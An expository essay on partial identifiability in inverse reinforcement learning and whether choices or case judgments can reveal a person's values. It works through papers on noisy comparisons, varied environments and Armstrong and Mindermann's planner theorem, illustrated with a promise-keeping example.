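An observer can also learn more from two kinds of data together than from either alone. For example, action values leave ambiguity from outcome redistribution, which the total rewards of whole histories resolve. Those totals leave some ambiguity from potential shaping, which action values resolve. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues regret, however, that most kinds of data seem to have similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same.

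### Why mistakes can be informative

The table shows that noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because, as with noisy choices, the judge's error rate shows how strong the preference is. Under the Boltzmann model, a judge who prefers a single step to an empty fragment with probability p assigns that step a reward of (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)). If β = 1 and a judge, on 73 per cent of occasions, prefers keeping a promise to nothing happening, the reward for keeping it is about 1. At 88 per cent, the reward is about 2. A judge who never erred would prefer keeping the promise every time, whether the reward was 1 or 2.

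Economists call information about the order of preferences ordinal and information about the size of the differences between them cardinal. Noiseless comparisons provide ordinal information, while Boltzmann noise adds cardinal information.

The extra information depends entirely on the form of the noise. Suppose a judge picks the worse option 10 per cent of the time, however large the difference between the two. The better option then wins 90 per cent of the time in every pair, so the frequencies show only the order of the options. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the precise structure of the noise and will fail for many other kinds of noise.

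*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses a related problem in language models. It considers ratings in which each response has its own average value and its own spread around that average, and proves that pairwise preferences alone cannot determine both. For example, if every average and every spread doubles, people will prefer each response exactly as often as before. The paper proposes also asking about each response separately, to estimate how often its value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. This gives two equations for each response's two unknowns. The moral equivalent would be to ask whether each act is acceptable and whether it is admirable, as well as which of two acts is worse.

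Moral judgments raise a further difficulty because the formula requires the frequency with which one judge gives each answer to the same question, and people remember what they said last time. In practice, researchers would have to pool the answers of many people. A 73 per cent majority could then come from a group whose members all lean mildly the same way, or from one in which 73 per cent are certain of one answer and 27 per cent are equally certain of the opposite. An observer who applied the Boltzmann formula would infer the same weak preference in both groups, although the formula is the wrong model of the people in the second.

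### Why rankings fail when outcomes are uncertain

In a world without chance, every policy would lead to one known history, so a complete ranking of whole histories would be enough to choose the best policy. When outcomes are uncertain, such a ranking may be useless for this purpose.

Suppose everyone agrees that saving three people is better than saving one, and that saving one is better than saving nobody. A rescuer can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. If the rewards for saving nobody, one and three are 0, 1 and 3, the gamble is worth 1.5 and the rescuer should take it. If they are 0, 1 and 1.5, the gamble is worth only 0.75 and the rescuer should save the one person. Both sets of rewards rank the outcomes the same way, so the ranking doesn't determine which option is better. This is why noiseless comparisons are the only type of data in the table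 that may not be enough to find the best policy.

Comparisons of longer fragments sometimes settle what comparisons of shorter ones leave open. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice is then worth the same as taking the second action once. A judge who reports this tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards, and only the units remain open. In other environments no such ties exist.

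Lotteries are a more reliable source of cardinal information. If saving nobody has a value of 0 and the rescuer is indifferent between saving one person for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving three, then saving three is worth three times as much as saving one. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a rational agent's preferences between lotteries determine the value of every outcome, except for the choice of unit and zero point. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues restate this result in terms of rewards. Since a policy in an uncertain environment is a lottery over histories, someone who can rank all the lotteries can also rank all the policies.

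For moral inquiry, this suggests that the choice of cases matters as much as their number. Thought experiments usually stipulate what will happen. However many verdicts philosophers collected ranking outcomes that are sure to happen, they still would not know how the same person would judge risky options. This is an inference from the theorems, and it assumes only that the person's moral principle weighs outcomes by their probabilities. The principle need not be read as a reward to be accumulated over time.

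### Settling for a class of principles

The same test applies to moral principles if we treat case judgments as the data. If two members of a hospital ethics committee hold different principles but agree on every case that could come before them, including the risky ones, the committee can decide which treatments are permissible without finding out who is right. The committee uses the principles to produce what Dietrich and List call a rightness function, and both principles produce the same one. Someone who wants only verdicts may therefore accept a class of principles, just as an engineer who wants only a policy may accept a class of reward functions.

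Put this way, the argument is nearly a tautology, because principles that agree on all verdicts are interchangeable for anyone who wants only verdicts. It becomes informative when the data and the use differ, as when an observer infers what is best from imperfect conduct. It also helps identify other uses that would need more information. If no permissible option is left, the committee might have to choose the lesser of two wrongs. Verdicts on what is right would not settle that choice, just as optimal behaviour did not reveal how Ruth and Ines rank their flawed friends. Explaining a verdict to a patient's family would also require more than the members' agreement on verdicts.

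The reassuring results also rely on a technical assumption, that the chooser discounts the future exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over the near future and more gently after that. Such a person may resolve on Monday to apologise on Friday and then, on Friday, put it off. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that the behaviour of such choosers generally does not contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy. Finding that policy is the most basic use of an inferred reward, and the class of rewards that fits their behaviour is too wide for it.

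### Measuring the harm

When the class is too wide, the test of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues returns a plain "no", however small the disagreement. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, replace this answer with a number. They take the set of all reward functions that fit the data, which they call the feasible set, and define a loss L(r, x) for each decision x, meaning how much worse x is than the best decision if r is the true reward function. They then choose the decision whose largest possible loss is smallest:

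min over x of (max over feasible r of L(r, x)).

They call the resulting number the uninformativeness of the data for that use. If it is zero, the ambiguity is harmless. If it is small, an observer may be willing to tolerate the ambiguity, and if it is large, she needs more data or must accept the risk. They criticize the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and treating it as the true one, without estimating how much harm the mistake might do.

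Their simplest example has one state, three actions and two feasible reward functions. The first gives the actions rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 1 − Δ, 1 and 0, where Δ is small. The best action differs between the two functions, so the data fail the yes-or-no test. But someone who takes the first action loses nothing if the first function is true and only Δ if the second is. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that mixing the first two actions equally would be better still, but this is a mistake, because that mixture loses 0.5 if the first function is true. The best mixture takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + Δ). For Δ = 0.1, that is about 91 per cent of the time, and the largest possible loss is about 0.09.

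They also tested the method in a small simulation. Alice, the simulated person, assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to a ball, a square and a triangle that lie on a three-lane road. The algorithm had to estimate how strongly she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. The algorithm received a total of six demonstrations and comparisons consistent with Alice's values, which left open every answer from −0.62 to 1.02. It chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary choice from that range could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

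The midpoint was fairly close to the truth, but the range included negative numbers, so the evidence did not even show which of the two policies Alice prefers. A cautious method limits the damage from this ambiguity but does not supply the missing information.

When the task is to choose a reward function, the safest choice may lie outside the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli find this counterintuitive. The moral counterpart is odder, because a compromise between principles that each fit all of someone's case judgments might contradict some of those judgments.

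Choosing for the worst case would also require more structure than moral principles usually have. In the three-action example, the first action is safe because its value under the second reward function is almost as high as that of the best action. A principle that simply forbids the action, without degrees of wrongness, gives no basis for calling the loss small. The losses must also share a scale. Lazzati and Metelli ensure this by confining all rewards to the range from 0 to 1. Nobody has done this for moral principles, and if one principle's verdicts were expressed in numbers a hundred times larger than its rival's, it would dominate every worst-case calculation without being any more plausible.

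### The same environment

The claim that ambiguity is harmless for finding the best policy assumes that the observer uses the learned reward function in the environment where she learned it, with the same transition probabilities and discount factor. Skalse considers the ambiguity unproblematic if this assumption holds and the behavioural model is correct.

The case of Ruth and Owen shows how easily the condition can fail. Suppose their friends become so forgiving that the friendship survives a broken promise, and suppose each act keeps the reward it had before. Ruth still does best to keep her promises, which has a value of 2, while breaking one and then keeping the rest has a value of 1. Owen gets 2 for every promise he breaks and 1 for every promise he keeps, so he should now break them all. An observer who had treated the two as interchangeable would be wrong about one of them.

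The equivalence defined by Amin and colleagues does not depend on this condition, because it covers every environment. But it is much harder to establish, since it requires evidence from many tasks. A defender of the harmless view can therefore accept a wide class of reward functions and stay in one environment, or look for a narrow class that is safe anywhere. The first option is reasonable for an engineer whose robot will work in a single factory. It suits moral principles less well, because people often consult them about new situations.

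## The view that more varied situations remove the ambiguity

New situations cause trouble for an observer who has settled for a class of reward functions, but they also provide evidence. Ruth and Owen behaved identically until their friends became forgiving, and anyone who watched them afterwards could tell them apart. On this view, observers face so much ambiguity because they usually watch people in a single environment, and adding well-chosen environments removes it. Economists have their own reason to want the true reward function. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so patterns in their old behaviour may not predict their new behaviour.

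### Choosing the experiments

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into representational and experimental unidentifiability. No experiment can remove representational unidentifiability, which consists of the constant reward function and changes of unit or zero point. Experimental unidentifiability remains only because the observer has not seen enough environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also value a square y that lies on the way. If the experimenter rebuilds the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent then goes to y, it must value y as well.

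"Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that an experimenter who can arrange any transition probabilities can eliminate experimental unidentifiability for rewards that depend only on the state. The experimenter starts by pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay or move to the other state of the pair. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. The experimenter assigns the best state a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0. In every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying permanently and a gamble, which leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. An agent that accepts the gamble at α = 0.5 values its present state at no more than 0.5, so the experimenter next tries α = 0.75. One experiment can test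 all the states at once, so ten such steps determine every remaining reward to within a thousandth. With d states and a tolerance of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε).

These gambles serve the same purpose as von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. Amin and colleagues describe a similar search in which the experimenter keeps the environment fixed and varies a known bonus for being in each state. The bonus at which a person changes their behavior reveals how much they value the state. If the experimenter cannot choose the tasks, however, there is no such guarantee, because the same task might recur forever.

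Most experimenters have less control than this. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5.

### Two environments with the same reward

Cao and colleagues showed that two environments can be enough, even if nobody designed them for the purpose. Take two entropy-regularised choosers who have the same reward function but face different transition probabilities, different discount factors, or both. They could be one person at two times. For each chooser, the formula from the single-environment case expresses the reward in terms of the policy and the unknown values of the states. Since the reward is the same, the two expressions must be equal for every state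 s and action a:

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′).

The observer knows everything here except the state values v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, that makes n × k equations in 2n unknowns.

To see whether the equations have more than one solution, suppose that two solutions fit and subtract one from the other. The policies cancel. If w₁ and w₂ are the differences in state values, then for every state and action

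w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′).

Each side of the equation is a change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in one of the environments, so the equation describes the changes that would go unnoticed in both. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equation forces w₁ or w₂ to be constant. The only change that would go unnoticed is then adding a constant to every reward. They prove that, for such a pair, at most one reward function fits both choosers, up to an added constant. Amin and Singh's method also leaves the scale of the reward undetermined, because their agents never make mistakes.

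An advantage of observing behavior in two environments is that it can show that the model is wrong, because there may be no reward function that fits the policies in both. One environment can never show this, because any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits some reward function.

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is awkward to check directly. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replaced it with an equivalent test based on the number of independent equations, which is the rank of the coefficient matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this rank is 2n − 1, one less than the number of unknowns. They tried the test on 100 randomly generated pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them passed. A similar test covers three or more choosers.

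### Ruth and Owen in new environments

Suppose an observer watches Ruth in the original promise environment and again after her friends have begun to overlook every breach, so that breaking a promise leaves it standing. The discount factor is 0.5 in both. Write w for the differences in state values in the original environment and u for those in the new one, with subscripts S for a standing promise and B for a broken one. The four actions give four equations:

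- Keep: w_S − 0.5w_S = u_S − 0.5u_S
- Break: w_S − 0.5w_B = u_S − 0.5u_S
- Let it lie: w_B − 0.5w_B = u_B − 0.5u_B
- Make amends: w_B − 0.5w_S = u_B − 0.5u_S

The equation for keeping gives u_S = w_S. Substituting this into the equation for breaking gives w_B = w_S. The differences are therefore constant, and this pair of environments determines the reward up to a constant.

The observer can now work out the rewards. The arithmetic is simplest if Ruth and Owen are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. When friends overlook every breach, keeping and breaking a promise lead to the same future, so the odds of keeping it depend only on the immediate rewards of the two acts. Ruth keeps 73 per cent of her promises, which means that keeping has a reward 1 higher than breaking. Owen keeps only 27 per cent, so breaking has the higher reward for him, by the same amount.

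In the original environment, keeping had an advantage of 1.5 for both of them:

r(keep) − r(break) + 0.5 × (V_S − V_B) = 1.5.

A standing promise must therefore be worth 1 more than a broken one to Ruth and 5 more to Owen. Making amends had an advantage of 0.5 over letting the matter lie, so by the same reasoning the two actions have equal rewards for Ruth, but making amends has a reward 2 lower for Owen. Finally, keeping and making amends are the best actions in their states and both lead to a standing promise, so the reward for keeping exceeds the reward for making amends by V_S − V_B. If keeping has a reward of 1, then breaking, letting the matter lie and making amends have the rewards they started with, which are all 0 for Ruth and are 2, −2 and −4 for Owen.

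The observer has not yet taken into account how often Ruth and Owen each make amends in the new environment. The recovered rewards predict 62 per cent for Ruth and 73 per cent for Owen, and any other figure would show that the model is wrong somewhere.

A change in the discount factor alone can also distinguish them. The table compares the two changes.

| Environment | Ruth keeps | Owen keeps | Ruth makes amends | Owen makes amends |
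|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, γ = 0.5 | 82% | 82% | 62% | 62% |
| Friends overlook breaches, γ = 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 62% | 73% |
| Original, γ = 0.8 | 86% | 95% | 69% | 88% |

At γ = 0.8, both still do best by keeping promises and making amends, so perfectly optimal choosers would remain indistinguishable. They differ only in how often they lapse. Compared with Ruth, Owen gains 2 on entering the broken state and loses 4 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later loss counts as 2 and cancels the gain. With 0.8, it counts as 3.2, so each entry into the broken state lowers Owen's discounted return by 1.2 more than Ruth's.

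Rolland and colleagues prove that changing the discount factor is enough to identify the reward exactly when observing one chooser in the same environment would identify a reward that depends only on the state. The promise environment meets this condition.

### Acts and results

Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, yet Owen's rewards are a shaped version of Ruth's and his best policy changed when his friends became forgiving. It changed because the calculation above attached his extra 2 to the act of breaking a promise, whatever its result, while the term that shaping adds depends on the state he reaches. The 2 originally came from ending up in the broken state, which has a potential of 4. If friends overlook the breach, he ends up in the standing state, which has a potential of 0, so shaping adds nothing and he would keep his promises as often as Ruth does.

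Varying the transition probabilities therefore identifies the reward only if rewards belong to acts. Suppose Owen gets his reward of 2 for bringing about a broken promise. With a discount factor of 0.5, he and Ruth would make the same choices however the consequences of their acts changed. An observer who assumed that rewards belong to acts would wrongly attribute Ruth's rewards to Owen, and would discover the mistake only if the discount factor changed.

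### Deadlines and other people

A deadline can replace a second environment, because the future matters less as the end approaches. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Kim and colleagues, analysed this case for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to stochastic ones. The approach works only if the reward function stays the same at every step, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the chooser's possible paths are varied enough.

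In the promise example, two steps are enough. If nothing follows the last step, only immediate rewards count there, and Ruth keeps 73 per cent of her promises while Owen keeps 27 per cent. One step earlier, Ruth keeps 82 per cent and Owen 73 per cent. Their choices at the last step show the differences in reward within each state, and comparing these choices with those one step earlier shows how much better a standing promise is than a broken one.

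Other people's behaviour is also part of the situation. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds, as when rangers plan patrols and poachers react. It shows that in some games even unlimited observations of the follower's response to one fixed policy are not enough for the leader to plan well, so the leader has to vary its policy. This suggests that someone's dealings with honest people may not reveal how they think cheats should be treated.

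Some environments are more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two environments, in which a learner taught in the first recovers a reward that works in both, while a learner taught only in the second may fail in the first. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the next environment by how much it is expected to reveal. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version of this method did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The agent then wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the accessible squares equally.

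### Varying the aftermath, the odds and the delay

None of these papers applies its theorems to moral principles, but the theorems suggest a way to design moral cases. To find out whether someone objects to breaking a promise in itself or only to the consequences, one would keep the act the same and vary the consequences (nobody ever finds out), their probability (friends overlook some breaches) or their timing (the damage to trust appears only years later).

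Varying the odds is useful when a judge gives only plain verdicts and makes no informative errors. Suppose friends overlook a certain share of breaches, after which the promise still stands, and Owen judges by his own rewards without mistakes. He would approve of breaking promises once that share exceeded 60 per cent, whereas Ruth would never approve. The share at which Owen's verdict changes gives the observer an exact equation for his rewards, much as the gambles do in Amin and Singh's procedure. Philosophers can stipulate any outcomes they like, so they have nearly as much freedom as Amin and Singh's all-powerful experimenter.

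Even with this freedom, we cannot learn everything people value from their choices. Rolland and colleagues prove that we cannot identify the reward function, however many choosers we observe, if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, including the choosers' actions. Suppose the state of the promise environment also records whether the country is at war. Subtracting 10 from every wartime reward would make Ruth's life worse but would not change any of her choices, because she can't affect the war. We therefore cannot infer from how she treats promises how bad she thinks war is, which would matter if she became prime minister and could affect whether the country went to war.

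Restricting the form of the reward can reduce the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, in which productivity varied independently of the firm's actions. Two environments gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations required. But when the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, the data determined the weights exactly. The moral equivalent would be to assume which considerations are relevant and ask only how much each one counts.

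### What the theorems assume

All of these results require the reward function to stay the same while the situation changes. If the data come from two people, the observer must assume that they share a principle, which is often the question at issue. Even one person may not have a fixed reward for an act. Someone might think that a promise no longer binds if nobody would mind the breach. Changing the aftermath would then change the reward too, and the observer would be comparing two reward functions. The observer may detect this if no single reward function fits the data, but in the promise example only one frequency is left over to test the model.

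People's values can also change over time, and if the reward may differ at every step, much of the ambiguity returns. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the final step and extends each period for as long as a single reward function fits it. It provably finds the smallest possible number of changes, but the preference for few changes is an assumption about the chooser. For example, someone who starts breaking promises as a deadline approaches may have had the same values all along, or their values may have changed.

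The observer must also know both environments, including the discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider experts who share a goal but differ in how far ahead they look, such as intensive-care teams that take patients off ventilators at different speeds. They show that if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits or the one that fits is unique up to a constant but may be false.

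Suppose Ruth's true discount factors are 0.5 and then 0.8, but the observer believes they are 0.5 and 0.6. The observer will find that rewards of 0 for keeping, 0 for breaking, −2 for letting it lie and −3 for making amends fit all four frequencies perfectly. The observer will conclude that Ruth sees no difference between keeping and breaking a promise in themselves and dislikes only the aftermath, which is the reverse of the truth, and she could not detect the mistake from the data. More choosers may help, since Yao and colleagues found that with more than two experts only a small set of discount factors usually fitted.

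Moral cases raise a similar problem. A philosopher may stipulate that nobody will discover a broken promise, but a reader who doesn't fully believe this will judge a different case from the one described. The theorems also assume that the behavioural model is known, which sceptics about inferring values from choices reject.

Finally, the environments must differ enough. Suppose Ruth's and Owen's friends now overlook one breach in a hundred. This environment and the original one are still value-distinguishing, so unlimited data would remove the ambiguity. But Ruth would keep 81.7 per cent of her promises and Owen 81.4 per cent, and an observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell them apart. The observer would have to multiply the small change in the log-odds by 200 to find the difference in value between a standing and a broken promise, which would also multiply any error in her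 estimates. Cao and colleagues warn that the practical usefulness of their theorem depends on this kind of sensitivity.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an extreme example. An agent prefers one of two states, but in both of the environments where it is observed, its actions have almost no effect on which state it reaches. This pair of environments passes the test of Rolland and colleagues, yet the exact opposite of the agent's reward function fits its behaviour almost perfectly. A machine that used this reversed function in an environment where actions did matter would do very badly. The paper therefore replaces the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the environments are, based on the angles between the sets of reward changes that cannot be detected in each one.

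To isolate a detail's moral importance, philosophers often compare two cases that differ only in that detail. If the detail hardly affects the act's consequences, such a comparison would do little to distinguish principles like Ruth's and Owen's.

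## The view that choices cannot reveal values without assumptions about the chooser

In the theorems about two environments, the observer could recover Ruth's rewards because he already knew how she turns rewards into choices. Sceptics object that nobody knows this about real people. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who assumed the student plans perfectly would conclude that the student wanted to miss it. Most people would say the student underestimated the work. But the same behaviour would fit a student who overestimated the work and had hoped to finish even later, and an observer whose model allows only for random errors cannot tell which explanation is right.

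### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this problem into a set of theorems, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018. They call the behavioural model a planner. Formally, a planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it includes all of a person's skill, biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy π if

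p(R) = π.

As in the earlier theorems, the observer knows the environment and the policy exactly and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function, there is a planner that makes the two compatible. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Ruth's habit of keeping promises is therefore compatible with a love of promises, a hatred of promises or an interest only in stamps, given a suitable account of how her values lead to her actions.

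Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a third kind of unidentifiability, in addition to the representational and experimental kinds that Amin and Singh distinguished. Observing behaviour in more environments does not remove it. Even if an observer recorded Ruth's behaviour in a thousand environments, some planner would still return exactly that record for any reward function.

### How wrong a guess could be

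Suppose a machine has to act on Ruth's behalf, knowing only her policy. Its regret under a reward function R is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy π that the machine follows:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the machine does, there is a reward function compatible with Ruth's behaviour under which its regret is at least half as large as regret can ever be:

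max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over R and π′ of Reg(π′, R)).

In the promise environment, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, every policy has a value between −2 and 2. The largest possible regret is 4, so the machine can never rule out a regret of 2 or more.

This is because any gain under R is an equal loss under −R, the reward function with every sign reversed. A policy's regret under R and its regret under −R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst policies under R, so at least one of them must be at least half that gap. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the same bound in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. In the published NeurIPS (2018) reviews, one reviewer thought that Armstrong and Mindermann's version added little to this, and that their real contribution was the argument about simplicity.

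### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Researchers call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems because they show that no method of inference works without assumptions. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. A planner that returns the same policy for every reward function looks contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to rule it out.

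To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. They then construct three absurd pairs that fit any policy. In Ruth's case, if she always keeps her promises and makes amends for broken ones, the pairs are as follows:

- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything. Ruth cares about nothing and keeps her promises anyway.
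- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Ruth does in each state and 0 for anything else. Ruth cares only about doing what she does.
- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever Ruth does and 0 for anything else. Ruth hates doing what she does and always picks what she hates most.

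All three absurd pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. A program that produces a compatible pair can produce the policy with one more short step, which applies the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also build each absurd pair from the policy, so none of the three is much more complex than the policy. If the shortest program for Ruth's policy had a million bits and each of these conversions took 100, every compatible pair would need at least 999,900 bits and each absurd pair at most 1,000,100, which is within 200 bits of the minimum.

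It would be easy to ban these three pairs by name. A fourth construction is harder to get rid of, because it starts from the right answer. Take Ruth's real planner and real reward function and reverse the signs of both. The reversed planner, −p, treats every reward function as the real planner would treat its opposite, so the two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

This pair describes Nora. Her reward is −1 for keeping a promise and 0 for everything else, so she would like to break every promise she makes. But she always picks the action that is worst by her own standards. Keeping a promise has a value of −2 for her and breaking it −0.5, so she keeps it. Once a promise is broken, making amends has a value of −1 and not making amends −0.5, so she makes amends. These are exactly the choices Ruth makes.

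Specifying Nora takes only two more minus signs than specifying Ruth. In the Boltzmann-rational model, one reverses the rewards and the other reverses the planner by changing β from 1 to −1. Nora and Ruth then keep their promises equally often, both in the original environment and when their friends overlook every breach. If an observer assumed the wrong sign of β, the method that distinguished Ruth from Owen would therefore attribute Nora's rewards to Ruth, and a machine that made this mistake would help Ruth break her promises. All the results in the previous sections depend on the assumption that β is positive, which is a very safe assumption but still one about the chooser.

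### What the argument proves and what it conjectures

These results show that some absurd pairs are simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair, meaning the one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is more complex (Conjecture 9), but they support this with informal arguments rather than a proof.

One argument is that the reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In experiments on the anchoring bias, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner has to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine, and do the same for every other bias in every situation. The absurd pairs contain no such detail, because under the first two Ruth never makes a mistake, and under the third she makes the same mistake at every step.

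Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that this detail is not already in the policy, because people who see the same behaviour disagree about it. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same actions in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answers to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Thinkers have also looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. Armstrong and Mindermann say that proposals such as John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgments until they fit together, "have been underdefined and disputed".

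The theorems about simplicity also depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair, making that pair the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign have short programs, and they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. In an appendix, they argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, since the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself.

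The NeurIPS reviewer who praised the simplicity argument objected that an earlier draft merely assumed the complexity of the reasonable pair, and called this a strong assumption. The authors' reply persuaded the reviewer, but the claim about complexity is still a conjecture.

### Could Occam's razor be enough after all?

Some readers on AI forums have defended the razor. They point out that the absurd pairs all contain a description of the policy. If the shortest way to describe Ruth's policy is to describe her real planner and real values and apply the planner to the values, each absurd pair would contain the reasonable pair plus a few extra bits. A search that began with the simplest pairs would then find the reasonable one first. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems are consistent with this, because the reasonable pair may be enormously complex and still be the simplest explanation of enormously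 complex behaviour.

In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each additional bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so an explanation that is ten bits shorter starts out about a thousand times more probable. Two pairs of "comparable" length could therefore have very different prior probabilities.

The same readers object that the argument would also show that Occam's razor is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions. One could instead posit an empty beginning and a single law stating that everything that happens will happen. This absurd theory, too, is nearly as simple as the simplest theory that fits.

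One answer is that physics depends less on Occam's razor. The essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish the two theories, but nothing that an engineer builds would depend on which is true. Two accounts of a person's values can also predict identical behaviour, but a machine that acted on one would do very different things from a machine that acted on the other. In the discussion below the essay, a commenter gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. An observer could decide that drinking coffee is a mistake and that the person would rather do without it, but the same kind of reasoning would also let the observer decide that avoiding heroin is the mistake.

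The defenders can reply that physicists also ask what would have happened in other circumstances, and the absurd theory gives useless answers to that. This seems right, and it leaves the conjecture open. But saving the razor requires a strong assumption, that the shortest description of a human being consists of a planner and a reward function. If the best theory of the brain had twenty interacting parts instead, people would still have to decide which parts were values and which were defects in pursuing them, and the length of the description would not help them decide.

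### Hume's gap

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of a famous problem in moral philosophy. David Hume argued that no set of facts about what is the case implies a conclusion about what ought to be. They put the person's reward function in the place of "ought" and the behaviour in the place of "is". In terms of probability, the chance of seeing a policy given a reward function is

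P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. An observer who has no view about which planners are likely has no value for P(p) and cannot begin the calculation.

The analogy is imperfect, because what Ruth values is a fact about Ruth. Someone could know that she cares about promises and still wonder whether promises matter. Inferring what is right from behaviour takes two steps, from behaviour to a person's values and from those values to what is right, and writers on AI often treat them as one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) lists several things that a choice might express, including a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity and a misunderstanding of the options. It concludes that no amount of behavioural data can determine which of these a choice expresses, because statements about what people chose are logically distinct from statements about what they ought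 to choose. But whether Ruth acted on a whim or a commitment is a question about her psychology, so Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" does not make it unanswerable. The planner theorem shows only that answering it requires assumptions about how she chooses.

Other papers focus on the second step. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that we cannot work out what we ought to do by studying what people do or already believe, since someone must first decide whose conduct is worth learning from. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) rejects one premise that would close the gap, that machines ought to reflect the values people display, because people regularly behave badly. Most people, for example, cheat a little. Trainers could remove the bad behaviour from the data, but the machine would then learn the trainers' principles.

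Recovering a person's moral principles requires only the first step, because the task is to find out what the principles are, even if they are false.

### Principles and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann write about actions, not judgments about cases, so applying their theorem to morality is an inference. A person's verdict on a case depends on a principle and on how the person gets from the principle to the verdict, including through attention, factual beliefs, reasoning and prejudice. If nothing is known about how the person gets there, any principle fits any set of verdicts.

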